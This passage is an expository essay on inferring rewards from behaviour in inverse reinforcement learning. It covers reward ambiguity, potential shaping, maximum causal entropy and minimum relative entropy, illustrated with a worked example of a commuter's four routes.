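# Inferring rewards from behaviour: maximum entropy, minimum relative entropy, the Bayesian Occam factor and description length

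## Why behaviour does not settle the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a rule that scores states or actions, from observed behaviour such as a driver's trips or a pilot's manoeuvres. It reverses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a designer writes down the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. Economists have studied nearly the same problem for decades under the name of dynamic discrete choice, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two fields together. The largest application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is a model of travellers' route preferences for Google Maps. It has 360 million parameters and is based on 110 million trips, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

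Such success does not mean that the trips revealed what the travellers wanted. Many different rewards, some of them absurd, fit any given record of behaviour, so an IRL method also needs a rule for choosing among them.

### The problem stated exactly

The usual setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, such as the junctions where a driver may be, and a set of actions, such as the roads leading out of a junction. The transition probability T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The MDP also has a reward function R and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the expected sum of rewards, each multiplied by γ once for every step of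 delay, and an optimal policy has the highest possible return.

The person or system under observation is the demonstrator, and a demonstration, or trajectory, is a recorded sequence of states and actions. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define IRL as determining the reward that "best explains" a set of trajectories, given an MDP without its reward function. The difficulty lies in defining "best". In one of the first papers on the subject, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed an optimal demonstrator and found a large set of rewards for which the observed policy is optimal, a condition they called degeneracy. The set includes the reward that is zero everywhere, since it makes every policy optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that the reward cannot be determined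 even from perfect information about optimal behaviour, so more data would not solve the problem.

One might reply that real demonstrators are not optimal, and that a more realistic model of them would dispose of the zero reward. It does. The common choice is softmax (or Boltzmann) choice, in which the demonstrator takes better actions more often but not always:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

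Here Q(s, a) is the value of an action, which is its immediate reward plus the reward the demonstrator can expect afterwards. The rationality coefficient is β. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and as β grows, mistakes become rare. Under this model, a demonstrator with a reward of zero would choose evenly among all actions, which few demonstrators do.

A person's mistakes help to identify their reward. If they never err, their choices reveal only which option they rank highest. If they err in the softmax way, they choose the second-best option more often the closer it is in value to the best, so the frequency of their mistakes measures the strength of their preference. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly how much each kind of behaviour reveals in the limit of infinite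 data. Softmax behaviour with a known β is compatible with fewer rewards than optimal behaviour is, but still with infinitely many.

### Rewards that fit equally well

The simplest way to change a reward without changing behaviour is to add a constant. In a single choice, adding 5 to the reward of every option multiplies every term in the softmax formula by the same factor, which cancels. Over a sequence of choices, adding a constant to each step is sure to leave behaviour unchanged only if the number of steps is fixed or otherwise under control, as Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) point out in their review of route-choice models in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*. If each road segment has a reward of −1, a route of three segments scores −3 and a route of five scores −5. Adding 1 to every segment's reward makes the routes tie at 0, and adding 2 makes the longer route score higher, by 5 to 3.

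Behaviour also doesn't determine the scale of the reward, because scale trades off against noise. A traveller who scores two routes at 1 and 0 and has a rationality coefficient of 2 picks the first route 88 per cent of the time. So does a traveller who scores them at 2 and 0 and has a coefficient of 1. The first traveller cares half as much about the difference between the routes but is twice as careful, and the choice probabilities depend only on the score difference multiplied by the coefficient, which is 2 in both cases.

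Potential-based shaping is less obvious. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that one can take any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and replace the reward R by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

without changing which policies are optimal. (Where trips end, the potential must be zero.) For an instance, let a driver go from home to the office either over a bridge or through a tunnel, with no discounting. The two legs by the bridge score −4 and −2 and the two by the tunnel −3 and −5, so the bridge wins by −6 to −8. Now give the bridge a potential of 10 and every other place a potential of 0. The leg to the bridge scores +6 and the leg away from it −12. Taken literally, this second driver loves reaching the bridge and hates leaving it. The total is −6 all the same, and no record of trips from home will tell the two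 drivers apart.

Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), because the potential that the driver collects on arriving at s′ offsets the drop in the value of s′. Lowering every action's value equally does not affect the choice among them, whether the driver is optimal or softmax. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves this for the softmax case and also states the converse. For an observer who knows the transitions, the discount factor and the noise level, two rewards on states and actions that produce the same softmax policy differ only by shaping. Skalse and colleagues find another way rewards can differ without changing behaviour if the reward may also depend on where an action happens to lead. When an action leads with equal chance to a green light or a red one, scoring the lights +1 and −1 produces the same behaviour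 as scoring both 0.

Rawat and Rust give an example of a shaped reward that fits the observed behaviour perfectly but explains little. The reward of each action is the logarithm of its probability under the observed policy. This reward belongs to the same shaped family as the true one, but it implies only that the demonstrator wanted to take each action exactly as often as they did. That is enough for copying the behaviour in the same surroundings, but not for predicting what happens after a road closes, because shaped rewards that produce the same behaviour under one set of transitions can produce different behaviour under another.

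The features can also make the reward ambiguous. Most IRL methods, at least the older ones, write the reward as a weighted sum, R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …, in which each feature φ is a measured property such as length, noise or price. If every available route crosses the same toll bridge, the toll adds the same amount to all of them, so any weight on it fits the traveller's choices equally well. If the quiet streets are always the tree-lined ones, the choices depend only on the sum of the two weights, and we can't tell whether the traveller likes quiet or trees. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes the form of ambiguity that does the most harm in practice, in which two rewards differ only in states that the demonstrations never reached. That difference may change the optimal policy, whereas scale and shaping never do and can often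 be ignored.

All of this still assumes that the observer knows the planner, which is the mapping from the demonstrator's reward to their behaviour. Without that assumption, behaviour leaves the reward much more ambiguous. A traveller with reward R and a rationality coefficient of 1 makes the same choices as a traveller with reward −R and a coefficient of −1, who reliably prefers what is worse for them. Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 theorem shows that the problem is general, and milder versions of it are common in everyday life. Tran and colleagues consider a commuter who drives around a tolled road. The detour could reflect dislike of the toll, a school deadline, lack of access to a vehicle, incomplete information, a gap in the GPS record or congestion caused by other drivers, and a sufficiently flexible reward function can fit the detour whichever of these explains it.

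Economists attribute the randomness in softmax choice to passing tastes that the traveller feels but the observer cannot see, while the IRL literature usually attributes it to a bonus for varying one's actions. Kang shows that, with matching scales, the two accounts predict exactly the same data. Whether a reward fits the behaviour therefore depends on the model of the demonstrator. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) accordingly defines the "feasible set" of rewards separately for each of three such models.

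### Four routes to work

Consider a traveller who can choose each morning among four routes, which differ in being short or long and quiet or loud. Over 20 trips the record is this:

| Route | Trips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Short, quiet | 10 | 0.5 |
| Short, loud | 6 | 0.3 |
| Long, quiet | 2 | 0.1 |
| Long, loud | 2 | 0.1 |

Of the 20 trips, 16 are short and 12 are quiet. The MDP has one state and four actions, each of which ends the trip. Shaping can only add a constant to the reward here, and setting the rationality coefficient to 1 fixes the scale by convention. Let the reward be a weight w_short if the route is short, plus a weight w_quiet if it is quiet. Does the traveller value quiet, that is, should w_quiet differ from zero?

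There is something to be said for yes. Three trips in five were quiet, and among the short routes, where most of the evidence lies, the quiet one was ahead by 10 to 6. On the other hand the long routes split evenly, and a traveller who decided between quiet and loud by tossing a coin would make 12 or more quiet trips out of 20 about one time in four. (The same coin would produce 16 or more short trips only about six times in a thousand, so the taste for short routes is hardly in doubt.)

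Comparing the traveller's choices to coin flips also assumes that someone with no preference would take a quiet street half the time. Perhaps the traveller follows a navigation app that proposes a quiet street on most mornings. Then 12 quiet trips out of 20 may be fewer than we would expect from someone with no preference, and the traveller may even dislike quiet streets. A few hundred more trips would address the worry about chance, but we still wouldn't know how often someone with no preference would take a quiet street.

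### Entropy and code length

To choose among rewards in a principled way one needs to measure how spread out a probability distribution is, and how far one distribution lies from another. The entropy of a distribution p is

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and it measures uncertainty in bits. A traveller who used the four routes equally often would have an entropy of 2 bits, the most that four options allow. The traveller in the table has 1.69 bits, and one who never varied the route would have none. Papers on IRL mostly use natural logarithms, which changes the unit and nothing else.

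The relative entropy of p from q, or Kullback-Leibler divergence, is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x) / q(x))

The relative entropy of p from q is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It generally differs from the relative entropy of q from p. The traveller's shares have a relative entropy of 0.31 bits from an even split over the four routes, which is the entropy of the even split (2 bits) minus that of the shares (1.69 bits).

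Code length is the number of bits needed to state something under a given code. If the traveller reports each morning's route in binary, two digits per trip are enough, and the 20 trips take 40 bits. A better code gives shorter code words to the routes the traveller takes more often. Suppose 0 stands for short-quiet, 10 for short-loud, 110 for long-quiet and 111 for long-loud. No code word is the beginning of another, so a reader can divide up a run of digits without commas, and the 20 trips take 10 × 1 + 6 × 2 + 2 × 3 + 2 × 3 = 34 bits.

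This second code implies a probability distribution over the routes. Because 0 is a code word, no other word may begin with 0, so that word uses up half of all the possible strings of digits. The word 10 uses up a quarter, and the three-digit words an eighth each. In general, a word of length L uses up a fraction 2^(−L), and the fractions cannot add up to more than 1 (Kraft's inequality). Using the code therefore amounts to giving the routes probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Conversely, for any distribution p there is a code in which x has length −log₂ p(x), rounded up to a whole number of digits, and coding many trips together in one block makes the effect of the rounding negligible. Code length is thus a logarithmic measure of probability, with shorter lengths for higher probabilities. The same applies to reward functions, so one with a probability of 1/8 before any data come in takes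 3 bits to state.

Entropy is the lowest average code length that somebody who knows p can achieve. Here it is 1.69 bits a trip, and the second code comes close at 1.7. Relative entropy is the average number of extra bits a trip needed when the code suits q but the trips follow p. The two-digit code suits an even split, so it uses 0.31 bits a trip more than the entropy.

Four principles use these quantities to choose among the rewards that fit. Maximum causal entropy chooses the most uncertain distribution over behaviour whose average features match those of the demonstrations, and infers the reward from it. Minimum relative entropy chooses the distribution that matches those features while departing least from a baseline distribution, such as the one the navigation app would produce. The Bayesian approach, which Ramachandran and Amir applied to IRL in 2007, weights a model by its evidence,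 which is the probability it gives the data after averaging over its parameters. The evidence includes an Occam factor, which penalises a model for putting prior probability on parameter values the data rule out. Minimum description length chooses the reward that gives the shortest total description, counting the bits needed to state the reward and the bits needed to state the trips given that reward.

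## Maximum causal entropy: the least committed behaviour that matches the data

Maximum causal entropy starts from feature matching, which for the traveller with four routes means that 80 per cent of the model's trips must be short and 60 per cent quiet. Abbeel and Ng justified this requirement in 2004. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, two policies with the same average features earn the same average reward, whatever the weights are. An imitator who matches the demonstrator's average features therefore earns as much of the demonstrator's reward as the demonstrator does, even if nobody ever learns the weights.

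But many different behaviours match the same features. Let x be the share of trips on the short, quiet route. The short, loud route then has a share of 0.8 − x, the long, quiet route 0.6 − x and the long, loud route x − 0.4. Any x from 0.4 to 0.6 matches the features. The traveller's record has x = 0.5, but a traveller who never took the long, loud route (x = 0.4) could have produced the same averages.

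Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled the choice with a rule that the physicist E. T. Jaynes had proposed in 1957, which is to take the distribution with the highest entropy among those that satisfy the constraints. Any other distribution would favour some paths over others for reasons that the features do not supply. For the four routes, setting the derivative of the entropy with respect to x to zero gives

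(0.8 − x)(0.6 − x) = x(x − 0.4)

and so x = 0.48. The four routes get probabilities of 0.48, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.08, with an entropy of 1.693 bits. The record itself has 1.685 bits, and the two extremes, x = 0.4 and x = 0.6, have 1.52 and 1.37.

The solution makes shortness and quiet independent, since 0.48 is 0.8 × 0.6. The model therefore favours quiet routes by 3 to 2 whether they are short or long, although in the record quiet routes outnumber the others only among the short ones. The difference arises because the two averages contain no information about whether the traveller's taste for quiet depends on route length.

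### The optimisation problem

A trip of several steps needs more care, since the demonstrator learns things along the way. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, therefore measured the uncertainty of each action given only what has already happened. With a discount factor γ, the causal entropy of a policy π is

H(π) = E_π[ −Σ_t γ^t ln π_t(a_t | s_t) ]

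where E_π is the average over the trajectories that π produces. Conditioning on later states as well would give a lower figure, because a later state can give away an earlier action. (A driver who is on the bridge at noon must have turned towards it before noon.) But the driver did not have that information when choosing.

The problem is then to

maximise H(π)

subject to E_π[ Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t, a_t) ] = φ̃

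and Σ_a π_t(a | s) = 1 for every state s and step t

where φ̃ stands for the average total of each feature in the demonstrations. The transition probabilities are known and fixed, so only the policy can vary. The number of steps is finite, and the policy may differ from step to step.

### From multipliers to softmax choice

The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a multiplier to each constraint and add the constraints to the objective. Write θ for the multipliers on the features and μ for those that keep the probabilities adding up to 1. The Lagrangian is

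H(π) + θ · (E_π[ Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t, a_t) ] − φ̃) + Σ_{s,t} μ_{s,t} (Σ_a π_t(a | s) − 1)

When there is only one choice to make, as with the four routes, its derivative with respect to the probability p of a route is −ln p − 1 + θ · φ + μ. Setting this to zero gives

p(route) = exp(θ · φ(route)) / Z

where Z is the sum of the exponentials over all the routes. This is softmax choice with a rationality coefficient of 1 and a reward of θ · φ. The weights follow from the odds. Short trips outnumber long ones by 4 to 1, so the weight on short is ln 4 = 1.39. Quiet trips outnumber loud ones by 3 to 2, so the weight on quiet is ln 1.5 = 0.41.

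With several steps, raising the probability of an action also changes everything that may come after it. Gleave and Toyer work out the derivative in full. Setting it to zero, and dividing by the discounted probability of being in state s at step t, gives

ln π_t(a | s) = θ · φ(s, a) + F_t(s, a) − V_t(s)

Here F is the expected discounted total of θ · φ − ln π over all later steps, and V collects whatever does not depend on the action. Let Q be the sum of the first two terms on the right. Then π = exp(Q − V), and because the probabilities in each state add up to 1,

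V_t(s) = ln Σ_a exp Q_t(s, a)

V turns out to have a second meaning. Since ln π = Q − V, the average of Q − ln π over the actions in a state is V, which makes V the expected total of θ · φ − ln π from that state onwards. We can therefore replace F by the value of the next state:

Q_t(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a) + γ E[ V_{t+1}(s′) | s, a ]

The equations for V and Q are the soft Bellman equations. The ordinary Bellman equations, which define optimal behaviour, are the same except that they use the largest Q instead of the logarithm of the summed exponentials. That logarithm is a softened maximum, which exceeds the largest Q by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. One solves the soft equations backwards from the last step.

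In these equations θ · φ appears exactly where a reward would, which is the argument for treating the multipliers as reward weights. Gleave and Toyer say that this leaves us "(somewhat) justified" in doing so. The hedge is fair, because a multiplier is primarily the rate at which the highest attainable entropy falls as the required feature average rises. Here the multiplier is 1.39, so raising the share of short trips from 80 to 81 per cent would lower that entropy by about 1.39 × 0.01, or 0.014 nats. To interpret the multiplier as a desire for short routes, we must also assume that the traveller really does choose by softmax, whether out of error or for some other reason.

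A randomising policy can match demonstrations that are not optimal for any reward. In their 2010 paper, Ziebart and his co-authors tested this on a simulated helicopter. They generated five training flights of 100 steps each by adding noise to the actions of a controller designed for hovering. A rival method, maximum margin planning, looks for a cost function that makes the flights close to optimal. It did badly because no cost function had an optimal trajectory with the same features as the flights. The maximum causal entropy model matches the features by construction. The controller that was optimal for its inferred costs flew at least as well as the demonstrations, measured by the true costs.

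The derivation finds a point where the derivatives vanish, but we still need to show that it is a maximum. Gleave and Toyer note that the problem is not convex in general when the variables are the separate action probabilities, which are multiplied together along a trajectory. Ziebart and colleagues instead use the whole product of action probabilities as the variable. The entropy is concave in that product and the constraints are linear, so the point is a global maximum.

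A recent formulation gets the same benefit from occupation measures, which record how often each pair of state and action occurs. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) uses them for very large populations in which each individual responds to the distribution of all the others. Two 2025 papers from the same group treated populations that discount the future, first with linear rewards and then with a much more flexible class. The 2026 paper keeps the 2010 principle unchanged but replaces discounted reward with long-run average reward. The usual proof that the soft Bellman equations have a single solution, and that repeated updating will find it, then no longer applies, so much of the paper develops a substitute.

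### The same weights by maximum likelihood

Suppose that we had never heard of entropy and simply assumed that the traveller follows a softmax policy with a linear reward. We would then look for the weights that make the record most probable. For a single choice, the average log-likelihood per trip is

L(θ) = θ · φ̃ − ln Z(θ)

The derivative of ln Z is the model's average of the features, so the gradient of L is φ̃ − E_θ[φ], the observed features minus the expected ones. This gradient is zero exactly when the two match. With both weights at zero, the four-route model expects half the trips to be short and half to be quiet, so the gradient is 0.3 for short and 0.1 for quiet. Following the gradient raises both weights until they settle at 1.39 and 0.41.

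For sequences, the log-probability of the actions in a trajectory is the sum of Q − V over its steps. (With discounting, later steps count for less in the sum.) When we replace each Q by the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, each later V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the first one survives:

L(θ) = θ · φ̃ − V_0(s_0)

up to a constant that doesn't depend on the weights. To differentiate V_0, note that the gradient of V in a state is the average of the gradient of Q over the policy's actions, and that the gradient of Q is φ plus γ times the expected gradient of the next V. Following this through to the last step gives the expected total of the features under the policy. So the gradient is again observed minus expected features.

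Maximising the feature part of the entropy problem's Lagrangian over policies, with θ fixed, gives V_0(s_0) − θ · φ̃, which is −L(θ). The best multipliers θ minimise this quantity, so they maximise the likelihood. An algorithm can alternate between solving the soft Bellman equations for the current θ and moving θ along the gradient of L until the features match.

The cancellation assumes that the states following each action occur in the data with their true frequencies, which may not hold in a small sample. Suppose a commuter takes a daily ferry that is on time half the time, but happens to be on time on seven of the ten recorded days. If punctual arrival is a feature, matching the data exactly requires a policy that arrives on time 70 per cent of the time, and no such policy exists. In 2010, Ziebart and his co-authors avoided this problem by computing the demonstrator's feature averages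 from the same known transition probabilities that the model uses, so that chance in the ferry's arrivals does not affect the inferred reward.

The entropy argument also depends on the reward being linear in the features. One can replace θ · φ with a neural network and still maximise the likelihood, but Gleave and Toyer point out that the result is then no longer justified as the highest-entropy policy with matching features, though it seems to work well in practice. Economists can derive the same soft Bellman equations without the entropy argument, as Rawat and Rust explain, by assuming that the unobserved tastes in their models have an extreme-value distribution. The entropy argument adds a guarantee that the likelihood argument lacks, which holds even when the demonstrator is not a softmax chooser.

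### The guarantee against the worst case

The guarantee concerns log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what actually happened. It applies to a game in which the predictor first announces probabilities for the actions and an adversary then picks the demonstrator's true behaviour, which can be anything with the required average features. Ziebart and his co-authors state in the 2010 paper that the maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case log loss in this game. Their formula lacks a minus sign, which Mai, Chan and Jaillet include in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), where they also sketch a proof. *Discriminative System Identification via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2013) traces this reading of maximum entropy to work by Topsøe in 1979 and by Grünwald and Dawid in 2004.

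The four routes show why. Under the fitted model, the log-probability of a route is a constant, plus 1.39 if the route is short, plus 0.41 if it is quiet. Its average therefore depends only on how many trips are short and how many are quiet, and the adversary cannot change either number. The predictor's average loss is 1.693 bits a trip whatever the adversary does. No predictor can guarantee a lower average loss, because the adversary can choose the maximum-entropy distribution, and predicting any other probabilities would then give an average loss above 1.693 bits.

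A predictor who copies the record announces probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. If the traveller keeps choosing in those proportions, this predictor's average loss is 1.685 bits, slightly less than the maximum-entropy predictor's. If the traveller's long-run shares are really 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, the copying predictor's average loss is 1.76 bits. The argument also holds for sequences, where the values cancel in the same way, so the maximum-entropy predictor's loss depends only on the features.

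The guarantee has demanding premises. The adversary must match the feature averages exactly, so these must be the averages of the true behaviour, which 20 trips can only estimate. If the traveller is indifferent to noise and will take quiet routes half the time from now on, the fitted model's average log loss will be 1.75 bits a trip, more than the promised 1.69. The transition probabilities must also be known. *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2013), a later version of the theory, describes the whole task as estimating an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. The constraints must be achievable, and the 2010 paper also assumes that every action has nonzero probability.

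More important for reward inference, the loss is defined on actions. The adversary picks behaviour, and the predictor never has to specify a reward, so rewards that differ only by shaping have the same loss in every round of the game. The guarantee also covers only the environment in which the features were measured. It does not ensure that the inferred weights will predict behaviour well if that environment changes, for example when a road closes.

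### Is it the least specific reward?

Maximum causal entropy selects the least committed distribution over behaviour that matches the data, but descriptions of the method often apply this property to the reward instead. *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Habryka, 2018) says that the method selects "the least specific reward function that is still consistent with the demonstrations". *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) describes the reward as the "most non-committal", but then explains this as making no additional assumptions about the behaviour, which is a different and better claim.

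In the four-route example, maximum causal entropy gives quiet a weight of 0.41, even though quiet's lead could be chance. An observer who wanted to commit to as little as possible about the traveller's tastes might well leave quiet out. With 11 quiet trips, the weight would have been 0.20. It is zero only if the split is exactly even, because the model must reproduce every average it is given, however small the sample.

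Suppose we add a third feature that records whether a trip was both short and quiet, as half of them were. The model now has to match three averages, and it reproduces the traveller's record exactly. The weights become 1.10 for short, 0 for quiet and 0.51 for the combination, as if the traveller liked quiet only on short routes. The reward is longer and more specific because we added a feature, though the trips and the principle are the same as before.

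In an extreme case, a traveller takes a short route on all 20 mornings. A softmax chooser with finite weights always has some chance of taking a route that isn't short, so the weight on short grows without limit as the fit improves. The distribution is still the least committed one that matches the averages, but the reward is about as committed as it can be, because shortness outweighs everything else.

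Gleave and Toyer describe the method differently, as choosing the reward whose policy has maximal causal entropy. This is accurate as long as the policy must match the data. Without that constraint, the method would choose the zero reward, whose policy is completely random. Of all the ways to score the four routes that give softmax policies of 80 per cent short and 60 per cent quiet, the one whose policy has the highest entropy adds 1.39 for a short route and 0.41 for a quiet one. Entropy is still a property of the policy, though. Alkır and colleagues make this clearer. They select the policy with maximum causal entropy among those that match, and describe the reward as "recovered implicitly" through the matching.

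A preference for modest rewards has to come from somewhere else, and one source is tolerance in the constraints. Ziebart and colleagues noted in 2008 that requiring the model to match the observed averages only to within some distance adds a penalty to the likelihood problem, proportional to the absolute size of the weights. With a tolerance of 0.1, roughly one standard error for the quiet share with 20 trips, entropy is highest when 70 per cent of trips are short and 50 per cent are quiet. The weight on short trips then falls to 0.85 and the weight on quiet ones to 0, though the latter is zero only because of the tolerance we chose.

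Despite their description, Gleave and Habryka add such a preference by hand. They infer rewards for several related tasks and penalise the squared distance between each task's weights and the average over all tasks. They tested this in a 9 by 9 grid of dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver cells, with three tasks whose rewards differed only in how they valued gold and silver. The learner received 1,000 trajectories for each of two tasks and between 1 and 100 for the third, and had to infer a separate value for every cell. Ordinary maximum causal entropy needed at least 50 trajectories of the third task to find a good policy, even in its best run. With the penalty, two trajectories were enough in all five runs. Much of the learner's gain came from an assumption about which rewards are plausible, and the entropy principle contains no such assumption.

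### Why causal entropy replaced path entropy

The 2008 paper applied maximum entropy to whole paths. When each action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so paths with equal rewards are equally likely. Ziebart and his co-authors contrasted this with a softmax model in which the demonstrator chooses each action by the value of the best path that follows it. Suppose three equally good paths lead from A to B, and two of them begin with the same turn. The softmax model gives those two paths 25 per cent each and the other 50 per cent, while the maximum-entropy model gives each path a third.

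They compared the two on the trips of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, recorded over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described road types, speeds, lanes and turns. On 7,403 trips not used for training, the most likely path under maximum entropy covered 78.8 per cent of the distance the driver drove, against 77.3 per cent for the action-based model. The average log-probability of a path, which measures the fit of the whole distribution, was −6.85 against −7.91.

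A road map suits this method, because a driver who turns left ends up in the street on the left. When actions have certain outcomes, path entropy and causal entropy are the same thing. When they do not, Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of the paths splits into two parts:

path entropy = entropy of the transitions + causal entropy

The entropy of the transitions belongs to the world, and a demonstrator can raise it only by seeking out situations with uncertain outcomes.

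For random outcomes, the 2008 paper weighted each path by the probability of its transitions times the exponential of its reward. This formula rests partly on the assumption that the randomness has a limited effect on behaviour. Suppose a demonstrator can take a sure reward of 1 or an even gamble on 0 or 2. Both are worth 1 on average, so under causal entropy both have a Q of 1, and the model predicts that the demonstrator will take each half the time. Under the older formula, the sure option has a weight of e¹ = 2.72 and the gamble has a weight of 0.5e⁰ + 0.5e² = 4.19, so the gamble's probability is 4.19 / (4.19 + 2.72), or about 61 per cent.

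The older formula adds the extra 11 percentage points because it treats the coin's outcome as something the demonstrator can partly choose. The winning path contributes 3.69 of the gamble's weight of 4.19, so 88 per cent of gambles win under this distribution, which no policy can achieve with a fair coin. If we instead hold the coin fair and maximise path entropy directly, the transition term adds ln 2 to the value of the gamble and raises its probability to two thirds, so that version has its own bias towards risk. Gleave and Toyer give a more extreme case, in which an agent can reach its goal by a safe path or try a shortcut that fails half the time with a penalty of 100. The older formula can still favour the shortcut if the discount factor is low enough.

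When we infer rewards from behaviour, the error goes in the opposite direction. Under the causal form, a demonstrator who takes the gamble half the time is indifferent between the options. The older formula can match the same behaviour only by subtracting 0.43 from the reward for gambling, so it makes a risk-neutral demonstrator look risk-averse.

Snoswell and colleagues show that the 2008 path formula can be derived without approximation, as the distribution over paths that matches the features while having the least relative entropy from the transition probabilities alone. They also find that the original algorithms only approximated the expected features, and that algorithms that compute them exactly recover rewards better. The new derivation does not change the 61 per cent, because the minimisation is still over all distributions on paths, including those in which a fair coin mostly comes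 up heads. Maximising causal entropy, by contrast, varies only the part of the distribution that the demonstrator controls.

Causal entropy shares a problem with the older form. Mai and colleagues consider three equally rewarding paths, two of which overlap almost entirely. Both forms assign each path a probability of one third. But a traveller would hardly see the overlapping paths as two distinct routes, so we would expect probabilities closer to a half for the separate path and a quarter for each of the other two. Mai and colleagues propose a more general entropy with an extra function, learned from the data, that can reflect such overlaps.

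This also affects the inferred reward. Suppose the short, quiet route splits for its last hundred metres to pass on either side of a small park, and we count the two sides as separate routes. The traveller's 20 trips are the same, but the model now has five options, three of them quiet, so a traveller with no preferences would choose a quiet one 60 per cent of the time. When we match the two averages again, the weight on short falls from 1.39 to 1.01 and the weight on quiet from 0.41 to −0.14. The traveller now seems to dislike quiet streets slightly instead of liking them, only because we counted one route as two.

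## Minimum relative entropy: reward as departure from a baseline

Maximum entropy starts by giving every listed option the same probability, so counting one route as two changed the traveller's apparent tastes. Stating the starting probabilities explicitly can avoid this. If each side of the park starts at 1/8 and each of the other three routes at 1/4, the weights return to 1.39 for short and 0.41 for quiet. Minimum relative entropy starts from such a distribution, called the baseline, and treats the reward as whatever moves the demonstrator's behaviour away from it.

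### Tilting the baseline

The rule selects, among all distributions that satisfy the constraints, the one with the least relative entropy from the baseline. Other names for it are minimum cross-entropy and the principle of minimum information. (Physicists who put a minus sign in front of the quantity call it maximum relative entropy.) With q for the baseline, the problem is to

minimise Σ p(x) ln (p(x) / q(x))

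subject to Σ p(x) φ(x) = φ̃ and Σ p(x) = 1

Attaching multipliers θ and μ to the constraints and setting the derivative with respect to p(x) to zero gives ln(p(x)/q(x)) + 1 − θ · φ(x) − μ = 0, and so

p(x) = q(x) exp(θ · φ(x)) / Z

This is an exponential tilt of the baseline. If a route has a feature with weight θ, its odds against a route that differs only in lacking the feature are e^θ times what they were under the baseline. The weights again stand where a reward would, and taking logarithms shows what they measure:

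θ · φ(x) = ln (p(x) / q(x)) + ln Z

Up to a constant, the reward of an option is the logarithm of the ratio between how often the demonstrator takes it and how often the baseline would.

When the baseline q is uniform over N options, the relative entropy of p from q is ln N − H(p), with H in nats, so minimising it maximises entropy. For demonstrations of several steps, one can measure the relative entropy of the actions alone from a baseline policy. The soft Bellman equations then keep their form, except that the sum inside V weights each exponential by the action's baseline probability.

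### The same trips under three baselines

Suppose that someone with no preferences would take a short route half the time and, independently of that, a quiet route with some fixed probability. The weight on short is then 1.39 as before. The weight on quiet is the logarithm of the traveller's odds of 3 to 2 divided by the baseline odds:

| Baseline share of quiet trips | Baseline odds | Weight on quiet |
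|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | ln(1.5 / 1) = +0.41 |
| 0.6 | 3 to 2 | ln(1.5 / 1.5) = 0 |
| 0.8 | 4 to 1 | ln(1.5 / 4) = −0.98 |

So the same 20 trips can imply that the traveller likes quiet streets, is indifferent to them or dislikes them, depending on the baseline. The evidence for dislike in the last row is also stronger than the evidence for liking in the first, because a traveller who followed the 0.8 baseline would make 12 or fewer quiet trips out of 20 only about 3% of the time, whereas one who chose by tossing a coin would make 12 or more about 25% of the time.

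All three rows lead to the same fitted distribution that maximum entropy gave, so more trips under the same conditions won't help us find out which baseline is right, but trips under different conditions might. Suppose the 0.8 comes from the navigation app, and one morning the app stops making suggestions. If the app was multiplying the traveller's odds, as in the last row, the traveller will now take quiet routes only 27 per cent of the time. If the app had no influence and the even baseline was right, the share will stay at 60 per cent.

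A baseline can also have structure that the features lack. Suppose the app proposes quiet streets four times out of five on short routes and half the time on long ones, so that the baseline is 0.4, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.25. Matching the two averages now gives 0.53, 0.27, 0.07 and 0.13, and the weight on quiet is −0.69. The fitted traveller favours quiet on short routes and avoids it on long ones. The reward penalises quiet equally on both, so this difference comes entirely from the app.

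The baseline therefore determines what "reward" means. If the baseline is the average behaviour of other commuters, the weight measures how this traveller differs from them, and a traveller who likes quiet as much as the average commuter has a weight of zero on quiet. If the baseline is the traveller's own behaviour last year, the weight measures a change in taste or circumstances. Both weights are valid, but it is easy to report one as if it were the other.

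### Why relative entropy?

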